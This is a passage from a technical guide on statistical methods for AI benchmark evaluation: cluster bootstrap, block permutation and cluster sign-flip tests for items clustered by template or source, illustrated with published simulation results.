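The fillings of a template have no order or distance between them, so any two are related in the same way. The cluster bootstrap therefore resamples whole templates and gives every pair of items within a template full weight. It needs no block length and doesn't cut any dependence at block edges, which removes the main cause of the bias in the maps.

In a time series, an analyst can treat distant blocks as nearly independent because correlation fades with distance, but this reasoning doesn't apply to templates. Two templates may give correlated results because one person wrote both or because both test the same weakness in a model. In BBQ, the stereotype test, most stereotypes have at least two templates. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new stereotypes should therefore draw whole stereotypes, with all their templates, instead of single templates.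 Merging clusters this way leaves fewer units to resample, which is also the drawback of lengthening blocks.

One way to look for such links is to resample at several levels and compare the intervals. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), an evaluation of AI models that predict what happens next in videos, resampled single trials, whole videos and coarser groups. Resampling single trials gave the same interval as the textbook formula, ± 0.0053 for one model. Coarser groups only made the intervals wider. Correlation between videos in the same group would have the same effect, so the widening doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the video level captures nearly all the clustering. Comparing intervals can show that a level is too fine, but the case for stopping at a given level has to come from how the items were made.

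### Coverage with many known clusters

The method works very well when an analyst knows the clusters and has plenty of them. Liu and Peng (2019) tested it for automatic speech recognition (ASR) in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. In ASR, recordings of one speaker tend to share errors. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong words divided by the number of words spoken. Each simulated test set had 3,000 utterances of 100 words, and two systems had true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5%. Errors were correlated within blocks of 5 or 30 utterances and independent between blocks.

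Liu and Peng generated 1,000 test sets for each setting and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true difference of half a percentage point:

| Correlation | Blocks of 5: ordinary | Blocks of 5: blockwise | Blocks of 30: ordinary | Blocks of 30: blockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 94.3% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
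| 0.2 | 86.2% | 94.9% | 54.4% | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 76.9% | 94.0% | 41.2% | 95.9% |

The ordinary intervals averaged 0.30 percentage points wide in every row, while the blockwise intervals widened to 1.05 points in the last row, which has blocks of 30. The design effect there is 1 + 29 × 0.4 = 12.6, which predicts blockwise intervals 3.5 times as wide as the ordinary ones and coverage of about 42% for the ordinary bootstrap. Both predictions are close to the observed values.

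These conditions were favourable because the method used the true blocks, there were at least 100 of them, all the same size, and an average utterance contained about ten errors. A safety benchmark, by contrast, may have a dozen sources and hardly any failures.

Liu and Peng then compared two real systems on recorded speech. Treating each of 235 conversations as a block raised the standard error of the improvement from 0.074 to 0.116 percentage points. On recordings of meetings, treating each speaker in each meeting as a block (135 blocks) raised it from 0.067 to 0.153. The improvements of 1.47 and 1.80 points were still much larger than their standard errors. Speakers in the same meeting share a room and a topic, so the standard error of 0.153 may still be too low.

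### Coverage with few templates or repositories

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for AI test sets, measuring coverage on real model results. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different values. Qiu took 250 templates with 20 problems each and had a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt every problem 64 times. Qiu treated the model's *pass@1*, the average success rate of a single attempt, on the whole pool as the true value. Qiu then drew 1,000 small benchmarks of 100 problems, each with the same mix of three difficulty levels and 16 attempts per problem, and checked how often 95% intervals contained that value.

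| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, item-level interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The item-level interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. Templates account for about three-quarters of the variance in results on this test, so ten problems from one template give little more information than one problem. Coverage in the first row exceeds 95% because each benchmark contained 100 of the 250 templates in the pool. If the target were all possible templates, coverage would be closer to 95%.

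Drawing whole templates fixed most of the problem, but with ten templates the intervals still missed the pool score three times as often as they should. Four of the ten templates were at one difficulty level and three were at each of the other two. If the bootstrap redraws templates within levels, the factor (k − 1)/k is only 3/4 or 2/3, and an estimate from three or four templates is also erratic.

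The bootstrap did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu took the public results of 129 AI systems and drew benchmarks of 40 tasks from eight, four, two or one of the repositories. The true value was each system's success rate on all 500 tasks. Coverage of the repository bootstrap fell from 0.91 with eight repositories to 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one.

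The zero follows from the algorithm. With one repository, every draw returns the same 40 tasks and the same score, so the interval has no width. With two repositories, a percentile interval runs from the lower success rate to the higher. Two independent, unbiased estimates lie on opposite sides of the true value about half the time, which is close to the coverage Qiu found.

Resampling whole clusters can be worse than ignoring the clustering when there are very few clusters. With a single repository, item-level intervals still covered the true rate 83% of the time. Repositories account for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks within a repository. The item-level interval reflects those differences but not the variation between repositories. The repository bootstrap reflects neither when it has only one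 repository to draw.

Some of the missed coverage on SWE-bench Verified comes from bias in the average score, not from the width of the intervals. Qiu drew repositories with equal probability, which gives small repositories more weight than they have among the 500 tasks and lowers the average score by 3 to 4 points. Weighting the results by task difficulty removed most of this bias.

### Borrowing the correlation from other data

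A benchmark with one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu's remedy is to get that information elsewhere. The evaluator estimates ρ from a pilot, which can be a separate set of problems or earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the item-level interval by the square root of the design effect,

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ̂)

where V is the number of problems per source and ρ̂ is the pilot estimate. On GSM-Symbolic, templates from 15 other questions gave a ρ̂ of 0.74. With ten problems per template the factor is 2.77, which turns an item-level standard error of about 3.4 points into 9.4, against an actual standard deviation of 9.2. Coverage on the benchmarks with several problems per template rose to between 0.93 and 0.98. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten other systems gave a ρ̂ of 0.037 and coverage of 0.94 to 0.95, even with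 a single repository.

The SWE-bench pilot needed no new model runs because the results were already public, and using three systems worked nearly as well as using ten. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation of 100 problems, so a new pilot is worthwhile only if the evaluator uses it for many evaluations. Cutting the GSM-Symbolic pilot from 15 questions to 6 lowered coverage at ten templates only from 0.93 to 0.90, but made predictions of the score's spread much less reliable.

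A pilot can also guide the choice of items before an evaluation starts. For t sources out of T, and V problems out of the N in each, a simplified version of Qiu's planning formula is

variance = (1 − t/T) × σ_b²/t + (1 − V/N) × σ_w²/(tV)

where σ_b² is the variance between sources and σ_w² the variance within them. The factors in brackets reduce the variance when the benchmark uses up much of a limited pool. With eight of the ten eligible repositories, for example, only a fifth of the between-repository term remains. On GSM-Symbolic the full formula predicted that ten templates would give a standard deviation 3.49 times that of 100 templates, and the measured ratio on held-out questions was 3.52. The textbook design effect gave 2.77. That smaller factor is still the right one for widening an interval, because the item-level standard error makes no allowance for a limited pool either.

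At ρ = 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Even at SWE-bench's low ρ, 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

The remedy assumes that the tested model's results cluster as strongly as the pilot data. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 (5th to 95th percentile), so the right factor for 40 tasks from one repository could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.0. Qiu therefore offers the pilot value as a figure for a typical system, which should be checked against the new system's own results. In a safety evaluation, the predecessor's ρ may also no longer apply if the developer has trained the new model to refuse some templates that its predecessor answered.

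The remedy failed for *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten, and a pilot of 24 questions raised these only to 0.88 and 0.82. The pilot estimates of ρ varied from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot. Qiu suspects that the small pilots measured the variation between templates poorly and that the simple factor leaves out terms that matter more for pass@16, but could not separate the two causes. Qiu advises labeling such intervals as uncalibrated. The same caution should apply to a safety score that counts a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts gets an unsafe answer.

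### What counts as a source

A good fit between the design effect formula and the data does not show that shared sources cause the extra variance. Qiu demonstrated this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems without source labels, by sorting the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each benchmark consisted of all the problems from 12 groups, item-level intervals contained the pool score only 58% of the time. The formula predicted the increase in spread fairly well (3.14 against a measured 2.87), and widening the intervals raised coverage to 95%.

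However, the groups were not sources, and some draws contained more hard problems than others. When Qiu fixed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary intervals covered the pool score 99% of the time without correction. Difficulty also explains much of the clustering on SWE-bench Verified, where allowing for it reduced the median ρ from 0.034 to 0.012. An evaluator should therefore first fix whatever the benchmark's design holds constant, such as the share of each hazard, and then estimate ρ for the sources that could still vary.

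GSM-Symbolic's own labels were too fine, because its 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, each with a template at two or three of the difficulty levels. Qiu first divided the templates at random within each level, and 28 to 37 of the original questions ended up in both the pilot and the held-out data. Dividing by original question instead left the pass@1 results almost unchanged, but lowered the pass@16 coverage from 0.87 to 0.85 with 20 templates and from 0.80 to 0.76 with ten. Part of that drop may come from the new pilot having fewer distinct questions, 15 instead of about 35.

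The overlap also means that Qiu's template bootstrap treated some related templates as independent. This can explain little of its low coverage at ten templates, since at most about a third of draws of ten templates would include two from the same question. The overlap would matter more in a benchmark that uses every version of each question. AgentHarm uses all four versions of each harmful behaviour, so a bootstrap meant to generalise to new behaviours has to resample the 110 behaviours and keep each one's four versions together.

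## Block permutation: what is rearranged and when the test is valid

The cluster bootstrap is an approximation that improves as the number of clusters grows, which is why its coverage dropped with ten templates and collapsed with two repositories. A permutation test keeps its type I error rate at or below the nominal level for any number of clusters, provided the null hypothesis implies the right kind of symmetry. The hard part is finding a symmetry that clustered data have.

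### The theorem and its proof

Ritzwoller and colleagues introduce the idea with an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. One of Fisher's colleagues claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served all eight in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who can't tell the difference has a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly, which is the p-value of a perfect score. This p-value depends on the random order of the cups and requires no assumption about how taste varies between them.

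Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1952 that a permutation test controls its type I error rate if its rearrangements form a *group* and none of them changes the joint distribution of the data under the null hypothesis. A set of rearrangements is a group if it includes leaving the data alone, the rearrangement that undoes each member, and the combined effect of any two members.

Let M be the number of rearrangements in the group and α the nominal level, say 0.05. The test computes the statistic for all M rearrangements of the data and reports a difference if at most a fraction α of the M values are at least as large as the observed one.

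1. Take any data set and list its M rearranged versions. Because the rearrangements form a group, starting from any version on the list and rearranging it in all M ways gives the same list again. The test therefore ranks every version against the same M values, and at most αM versions can rank high enough for the test to report a difference.
2. Average this over the data sets that the null hypothesis might produce. Each of the M versions has some probability of leading to a reported difference, and these M probabilities add up to at most αM.
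3. Under the null hypothesis, every version has the same distribution as the original data, so the M probabilities are equal. Each one is the type I error rate, which is therefore at most α.

The proof does not require independent items, a normal distribution or a minimum sample size. It holds for any statistic, as long as the analyst repeats the whole analysis on each rearrangement, including any search for the largest difference.

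Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, measured false alarm rates in tests of whether a sequence of observations changes at some point. Thresholds set for one split, chosen in advance, gave false alarms 4% to 6% of the time at that split. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest value over all 73 candidate splits, the rate rose to between 30% and 51%. An evaluator who looks through eleven hazard categories and reports the one with the widest gap between two models has the same problem, and can correct this by recording the widest gap over all eleven categories in every rearrangement.

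The test's validity depends on the rearrangements leaving the joint distribution of the results unchanged under the null hypothesis. The 500 results from 25 templates have 500! possible orders, but if results from the same template are correlated, most of those orders change the joint distribution by separating results that share a template. Block permutation uses a smaller group of rearrangements that preserve the correlation within blocks.

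### Which null hypothesis each rearrangement tests

Shuffling *within* blocks rearranges labels only among results from the same block. Suppose each of the 25 templates has ten polite fillings and ten rude ones, and an evaluator wants to know whether rudeness affects the model's safety. The evaluator shuffles the labels "polite" and "rude" among each template's own 20 results, so differences between templates cannot cause a false positive.

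The null hypothesis is that wording makes no difference in any template, which is stronger than no difference on average. Suppose rudeness typically moves a template's unsafe rate by ten percentage points, up in some templates and down in others, with an average effect of zero. With the within-template variance of 0.072 from the running example, the test would reject the null hypothesis about one time in eight. An evaluator who took such a rejection as evidence of an average effect on new templates would be wrong.

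*Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data* (Christiansen, Baumann et al., 2020) uses this kind of shuffle to study whether armed conflict in Colombia affected forest loss between 2000 and 2018. The researchers divided the country into cells of 10 by 10 kilometres. Average forest loss was almost 50% higher in observations with conflict, but conflict and forest loss are both more common near roads. The researchers therefore compared years within each cell and shuffled each cell's forest-loss figures among the years. They used the same new order of years for every cell, which kept each year's map intact and so preserved the dependence between neighbouring cells.

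They proved that this shuffle leaves the null distribution unchanged if the hidden causes stay constant over time in each cell and the remaining variation is independent from year to year. They estimated a reduction in forest loss of 0.018 square kilometres per cell per year (p = 0.578). A simple comparison, tested with unrestricted shuffling, gave an increase of 0.073 (p = 0.002). An analysis that shuffled only among observations at a similar distance from a road gave an increase of 0.049 (p = 0.168). The three analyses differ in their estimates as well as their shuffles, so the p-values don't isolate the effect of the shuffling method, but they show how much the answer depends on which null hypothesis the analyst tests.

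Shuffling *whole* blocks keeps each block intact and changes which group it is assigned to. This suits testing a property that all items in a block share, such as the author of a template. If one author wrote 10 templates and another wrote 40, the analyst shuffles the authors' names among the 50 templates, and each template keeps all its results. The null hypothesis is that both authors' templates come from the same distribution.

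This test can be invalid even when the two averages are equal. Suppose both authors' templates have an average unsafe rate of 20%, but the rates have a standard deviation of 20 points among the first author's ten templates and 10 points among the second author's forty. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then 0.2²/10 + 0.1²/40 = 0.00425. After shuffling, most of the first author's ten places go to the second author's more uniform templates, and the variance falls to about 0.2²/40 + 0.1²/10 = 0.002. A nominal 5% test would therefore wrongly report a difference about 18% of the time. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a general remedy, which here means dividing the difference by its standard error, recomputed for each rearrangement. The test is then approximately valid for equal averages in large samples, and it remains exact when the two distributions are the same.

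The last option is to *transform* the blocks. Every block stays where it is, and we toss a coin for each one to decide whether to alter it. The null hypothesis must imply that altering any selection of blocks leaves the joint distribution unchanged. One such test swaps two models' labels for a whole template at a time, and another rotates squares of a map.

### Rotating squares of a map

Gierse and Fried (2026), in *A robust nonparametric test for spatial isotropy in lattice data*, test whether the dependence between sites on a map is the same in all directions, a property with the name *isotropy*. Pollen that travels with the wind, for example, may make crop yields more alike along the wind than across it. Their measure of dependence is the *variogram*, the variance of the difference between the values Z at two sites that lie a step h apart:

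2γ(h) = Var(Z(s) − Z(s + h))

Under isotropy, the variogram for one step east equals the variogram for one step north. The test statistic combines the differences between variogram estimates for steps of equal length in different directions. On a grid of 24 by 24 sites, the test works as follows:

1. Cut the grid into 16 blocks of 6 by 6 sites.
2. For each block, decide at random whether to rotate it by 90 degrees or leave it alone.
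3. Estimate the variogram in each direction again, using only pairs of sites within the same block, because a rotated block no longer fits its neighbours.
4. Compute the test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these statistics that are at least as large as the observed one.

A rotation turns east–west pairs into north–south pairs, which makes no difference if dependence is the same in both directions.

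The method meets the conditions of Hoeffding's theorem only in part. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which is not one of the two options for a block, so the rotations are not strictly a group. This does not matter, because a half turn only reverses the order of the two sites in each pair, and the variogram does not depend on that order. A more serious problem is that neighbouring blocks are correlated, so rotating one but not the next changes how sites on either side of their shared edge are related. Under isotropy, rotating a block does not change the distribution of values within it, but rotating only some of the 16 blocks does change their joint distribution. The evidence for the method comes from simulation.

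Gierse and Fried simulated 1,000 maps for each setting, with dependence that reached 2, 5 or 8 steps. They tested block permutation against *subsampling*, an older method. Subsampling recomputes the statistic on every 5 by 5 patch of the map and compares the observed value with those results. They ran both methods with three variogram estimators, a classical one and two robust ones designed to withstand outliers, and ran each estimator with three sets of steps. The smallest set had one step east and one step north, the middle set added diagonal steps, and the largest also added knight's moves from chess.

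With dependence reaching 8 steps, the tests rejected isotropy this often on maps that were isotropic (smallest, middle and largest set of steps):

| Variogram estimator | Block permutation | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 6%, 5%, 6% | 7%, 8%, 11% |
| Robust (Genton) | 6%, 5%, 4% | 7%, 12%, 24% |
| Robust (MCD.diff) | 4%, 5%, 1% | 17%, 27%, 47% |

The error rate of block permutation stayed close to the nominal 5% or below it. Subsampling exceeded 5% in every case, probably in part because the 5 by 5 patches are smaller than the reach of the dependence. Block size mattered little for block permutation. On a 40 by 40 grid with the same reach and the classical estimator, its error rates were between 2% and 7% for blocks with sides of 5, 8 and 10.

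The test that gave the 1% in the table also had less power. When dependence reached √2 times as far in one direction as in the other, MCD.diff with the largest set of steps detected the difference only 14% of the time, compared with 68% for the classical estimator. When it reached twice as far, the figures were 54% and 99%. Gierse and Fried also calculated each test's power with a threshold that rejects exactly 5% of isotropic maps. This raised the figures for MCD.diff to 46% and 95%, so much of the loss came from a threshold that was too strict.

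The choice of statistic also affects power. If dependence reaches twice as far along a diagonal, it affects east–west and north–south pairs equally. With a short reach and the classical estimator, a test that compared only those two directions detected the difference in reach 4% of the time. Adding diagonal steps raised this to 98%.

Outliers can break the symmetry itself. Gierse and Fried replaced 20% of an isotropic map with a long, narrow patch of outliers, like a band of cloud in a satellite image. Block permutation with the Genton estimator then rejected isotropy about half the time, even though the underlying field was isotropic. The patch had made the recorded data anisotropic by spoiling more pairs in one direction than in the other. MCD.diff, which can handle patches of outliers, kept the error rate at its nominal level.

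These results are little evidence of how much blocks improve on item-level shuffling, because the comparison was with subsampling. The test's validity came from a symmetry specific to the null hypothesis of isotropy, not simply from cutting the map into blocks. That symmetry doesn't apply to items generated from a template, which have no spatial directions to rotate.

### Shuffling blocks of a time series

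Song did compare blocks with single observations. Each simulated series had 120 values, and each value was half the previous one plus fresh noise, so that neighbours had a correlation of 0.5. The null hypothesis was that the series does not change. For every split t from 24 to 96, the statistic compares the averages before and after the split,

√(t(120 − t)/120) × |average before − average after|

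and the test uses the largest of these values. Song compared it with the largest values from 199 random shuffles, either of single observations or of whole blocks. To measure power, Song added 0.85 to the second half of the series.

| Unit shuffled | Number of units | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 120 | 0.488 | 0.948 |
| Blocks of 5 | 24 | 0.104 | 0.704 |
| Blocks of 10 | 12 | 0.073 | 0.562 |
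| Blocks of 15 | 8 | 0.055 | 0.406 |
| Blocks of 20 | 6 | 0.045 | 0.220 |

When single observations were shuffled, the test falsely detected a change in almost half of the series that had none, so its high power is of little use. The error rates for the two longest block lengths are both consistent with 5%, because each is based on 1,000 series and so has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

A rough calculation explains most of this pattern. In a series like this one, correlation makes the variance of a long average about three times what it would be for independent values. Shuffling single observations removes the correlation, so the shuffled averages have only a third of the right variance. Shuffling blocks of length ℓ keeps a fraction 1 − j/ℓ of the correlation between values j steps apart, as in the block bootstrap. Blocks of 5 therefore keep about 74% of the variance, blocks of 10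 keep 87% and blocks of 20 keep 93%. For a single split in the middle of the series, these percentages imply error rates of about 26% for single observations, 9% for blocks of 5 and 7% for blocks of 10. Searching over 73 splits creates more chances of error when single observations are shuffled, which helps explain why the actual rate was 49%.

With few blocks, the test loses power because a large share of the reorderings leave the result unchanged. In 72 of the 720 possible orders of six blocks, the three blocks from before the change all come first or all come last, so the comparison at the midpoint gives the same value as in the original order. If the largest difference falls at the midpoint, at least a tenth of all orders give a value at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value will be about 0.1 or higher however large the change is. With eight blocks the share is 1 in 35,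 or about 0.03, low enough for a 5% test.

Song warns that the simulation does not establish that block permutation is valid in finite samples. The theorem doesn't apply because neighbouring values in the original series have a correlation of 0.5, while the values on either side of a join between moved blocks are nearly unrelated. Using longer blocks improves the approximation because there are fewer joins.

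Unlike blocks cut from a sequence, templates have no joins where reordering could break dependence. If templates are independent, have the same number of fillings and come from the same distribution, reordering whole templates leaves the joint distribution unchanged. But the number of possible orders also limits power here, and an evaluator with six templates cannot get more orders by cutting them into smaller blocks.

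### Zero correlation is not exchangeability

Shuffling items singly can be invalid even if their results show no correlation. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (Romano and Tirlea, 2020) shows why, using tests of whether neighbouring values in a series are correlated. Shuffling the series gives an exact test if the values are independent, but values can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

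In one of their examples, each value is the product of two neighbouring terms in a series of independent standard normal numbers:

X₁ = Z₁Z₂, X₂ = Z₂Z₃, X₃ = Z₃Z₄, and so on

X₁ and X₂ share the factor Z₂. Their product, Z₁Z₂²Z₃, averages zero because Z₁ is as often negative as positive, so X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because when Z₂ is far from zero, both tend to be far from zero too. Their product has a variance of 3, the average of Z₂⁴, whereas the product of two independent values with the same variances would have a variance of 1.

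The estimated correlation is essentially an average of such products, so its true variance is three times as large as the shuffled data suggest. A one-sided test at the 5% level then rejects the null hypothesis with probability

1 − Φ(1.645/√3) ≈ 0.17

In the simulations, the rate rose from 10% with 10 observations to 17.5% with 1,000. It reached 34% when each value was the product of four normally distributed numbers instead of two.

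The conclusion can also have the wrong sign. If the true correlation is slightly below zero, a two-sided test with an inflated error rate will often show a significant positive correlation. Romano and Tirlea construct cases in which the probability of this error comes arbitrarily close to one half.

They solve this by dividing the estimated correlation by a standard error that allows for dependence, and recomputing both after every shuffle. The test remains exact for independent data. For the dependent series, its rejection rate was between 5.3% and 5.8% with 1,000 observations, and mostly 6% to 7% with 20 to 100 observations.

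Something similar can happen when an evaluator compares two models item by item, with each difference equal to −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the models often disagree on some templates, with each model equally likely to be the safer one, and never disagree on others. The differences then have an intraclass correlation of zero, but they are not exchangeable between templates, because a 1 or a −1 makes further disagreements on the same template more likely. If the direction of each disagreement is independent of the others, the evaluator can still reverse the signs of single differences without invalidating the test, but cannot move differences from one template to another.

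### Random shifts

To test whether two map layers, such as rainfall and crop yield, are independent, an analyst can slide one entire layer across the other instead of choosing blocks. This *random-shift test* changes only the alignment between the layers and preserves the spatial dependence within each.

Shifting a layer moves part of it past the edge of the map. *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression* (Wi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two solutions. The *torus correction* joins opposite edges of a rectangular map, so whatever leaves one side returns on the other. This puts distant sites next to each other and often makes the test reject too easily. The *variance correction* keeps only the area where the two layers overlap. Since larger shifts leave fewer sites, it rescales the results to a common variance before comparing them.

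Wi and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate of the variance-corrected test approaches its nominal level as the map grows, but only for one statistic, the sample covariance. The proof assumes that the layers are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour is the same everywhere on the map, and that dependence extends only a limited distance. Song notes that circular shifts of a time series give an exact test in finite samples if moving the end of the series to the front leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

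Wi and colleagues also simulated maps with 100 sites under twelve combinations of trend and error structure. Random shifts with the variance correction kept the error rate at about 4% to 6%, the range expected of a valid 5% test. An alternative test fits a model of the spatial correlation, uses it to remove the correlation from the data and then shuffles individual values. It rejected too often in all twelve settings, even where its model was correct. Wi and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in estimating the correlation, and a larger sample did not fix the problem. An evaluator who models the correlation within templates and then shuffles the adjusted results individually would rely on the same kind of step.

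Random shifts themselves have no counterpart for templates, because a shift requires positions, and one template is not three steps east of another.

### What a benchmark has to supply

Hoeffding's argument applies to a benchmark only if its blocks can be rearranged without changing the joint distribution of the results under the null hypothesis. Sometimes the benchmark's design provides such a rearrangement. AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks, presents each behaviour at two levels of detail, each with and without a hint about which tool to call first. To test whether the hint matters, an evaluator can toss one coin per behaviour and, on heads, swap the results with and without the hint at both levels of detail. If the hint has no effect, the swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged, however strongly the four results are correlated.

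In other cases, whether a rearrangement is valid depends on how the benchmark's data were collected. To test whether a model is less safe on one hazard than on another in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, an evaluator could shuffle the two hazard labels among the 48 seed requests for those hazards, keeping all the attack prompts from a seed together. The test is valid only if the seeds for both hazards went through the same attacks, because a seed with harder attacks is not interchangeable with one that had easier attacks. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it applied to which seeds, so outsiders can't check this condition.

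Some safety claims can't be usefully tested by rearranging data. "The unsafe rate is below 5%" compares a model with a fixed number, so there is no second model or second group of templates to exchange labels with. An evaluator could subtract 5% from each template's rate and reverse signs at random, but this would be valid only if the templates' rates were spread symmetrically around 5%. When failures are rare, most templates have a rate of zero and a few have a rate far above 5%, so the symmetry fails. For such a claim, the evaluator has to use an interval with approximate coverage, such as one from a clustered standard error or the cluster bootstrap.

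## Comparing two models by swapping labels for whole clusters

When two models answer the same prompts, an evaluator can swap their labels, and Hoeffding's theorem applies if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. The item-level sign-flip test swaps the labels separately for each prompt, while the cluster version swaps them together for all prompts from the same template.

### The test and a worked example

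For each item, the difference is +1 if only model A gave an unsafe answer, −1 if only model B did, and 0 if their results agree. The cluster sign-flip test then works as follows:

1. Add up the differences within each cluster.
2. Add up the cluster totals to get the observed total.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster and, on heads, reverse the sign of its total.
4. Add up the cluster totals again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every pattern of signs, or for a large random sample of patterns plus the observed one. The p-value is the share of patterns whose total lies at least as far from zero as the observed total.

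Suppose a benchmark has eight templates with ten prompts each. The differences in unsafe answers per template, model A minus model B, are 8, 4, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0 and 0, and no template has differences in both directions. The total is 12 out of 80 prompts, so model A's unsafe rate is 15 percentage points higher than model B's.

The models disagree on 16 of the 80 prompts, 14 times to A's disadvantage and twice to B's. Swapping the two models' labels item by item gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of signs. The total is at least 12 from zero only when at least 14 of the 16 signs agree, which happens in 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 patterns in each direction. The p-value is therefore 274/65,536, or about 0.004.

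Flipping templates gives 2⁶ = 64 distinct patterns, since two totals are zero. The sum is +12 or more only when the totals of 8 and 4 are both positive and the four totals of size 1 add up to zero or more. This happens in 11 patterns, and another 11 give −12 or less, so the p-value is 22/64, or about 0.34.

The test can also provide a confidence interval. *Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) describes the standard method, which is to test many hypothetical values of the difference and keep those that the test does not reject. Here, the evaluator subtracts each hypothetical value from all eight template averages before flipping signs. This gives a 95% interval from −5 to +43 percentage points, compared with about +6 to +24 using the ordinary item-level standard error.

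### Why both p-values can be right

The two tests suit different null hypotheses. Suppose first that the models behave identically on every prompt, and that each answer is sampled and judged independently. If each model has probability pᵢ of giving an unsafe answer to prompt i, then the chance that only A's answer is unsafe and the chance that only B's is unsafe are both pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). When the models disagree on a prompt, the unsafe answer is therefore equally likely to be A's or B's, whatever the value of pᵢ.

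Under this null hypothesis, flipping single items is valid no matter how clustered the prompts are. Some templates may draw unsafe answers much more often than others, but this affects only how many disagreements each template produces, not their direction. In the example, 14 of the 16 disagreements went the same way, which would be very unlikely for 16 fair coin tosses.

Rejecting identical behaviour is not much of a discovery, because two different models will rarely behave identically. But item-level flipping also supports a more useful claim about the average difference on these 80 prompts. Let δᵢ be model A's true excess risk on prompt i and dᵢ the observed difference. The flipped totals have a variance of Σdᵢ², which on average equals

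Σ Var(dᵢ) + Σ δᵢ²

When the prompts are fixed and the answers are independent, the variance of the total is just the first term. Item-level flipping therefore overstates the variance, if anything, and in large samples its error rate is at most about 5%. The p-value of 0.004 is good evidence that model A is less safe on average on these particular prompts.

The evaluator may instead want to test whether the models are equally safe on average over *new templates*. Item-level flipping then fails, because one model may have an advantage on a whole template. In an extreme case, model A always gives unsafe answers on half of all possible templates and never on the other half, while model B does the reverse. The models are equally safe on average, but on a benchmark of eight random templates with ten prompts each, the item-level test reports a difference unless the templates split four and four.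 This gives a false positive 73% of the time. The cluster test reports a difference only if all eight templates favour the same model, which happens 0.8% of the time.

Less extreme variation also raises the false positive rate. In the example of 25 templates with 20 fillings each, the design effect of the difference was about 1.9 when the same templates were hard for both models. Item-level flipping would then give a false positive about 15% of the time. If template difficulty were unrelated between the models, with ρ = 0.33 for the difference, the rate would be about 47%.

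*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed mechanics problems from two families, beams and disks. Claude Opus 5 rejected 97.5% of 40 such problems when the prompt stated the relevant limit, and 47.5% when it contained a note instead. The results differed on 20 problems, and in all 20 the model rejected the problem only when the limit was stated. An exact McNemar test, which is equivalent to flipping the sign of each item's difference when results are yes or no, gave p = 0.0000019. Flipping whole families, however, could not give a p-value below 2/4 = 0.5. The evidence for an effect on these 40 problems is very strong, but results from two families can't provide statistical evidence that the effect extends to other families.

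The same paper also pooled results from three models and swapped the prompt labels for all the results on a problem together, because different models' results on the same problem are not independent. Only one of the 80 observations, which covered 40 problems, differed between the two prompts, so the p-value was 1.

### Shared judges and sessions

Item-level flipping can fail even when the models behave identically, if errors in testing or judging affect several items together. Suppose an AI judge grades model A's ten answers to a template in one batch and model B's in another. If the judge misinterprets the template in one batch, it may wrongly mark all ten of that model's answers as unsafe, shifting the ten differences in the same direction. Flipping whole templates accounts for this if each batch contains only one template.

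An error that affects both models in the same way is less serious. If the judge is too strict about a template no matter which model wrote the answers, swapping the labels still leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The strictness changes the unsafe rates but doesn't favor either model under the null hypothesis.

Neither test can correct for session effects when all of one model's answers come from a single session. If a tool failed throughout model A's run but worked during model B's, every template would show the effect. The evaluator has to prevent this when collecting the data, for example by alternating between the models and hiding their names from the judge.

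### Independent clusters and symmetric differences

The cluster test is exact if the clusters are independent and each cluster's difference is distributed symmetrically around zero. This symmetry holds if the models behave identically and no shared error favours one of them, because swapping their labels then reverses the sign of the difference without changing its distribution. Equal average performance over new templates does not guarantee symmetry.

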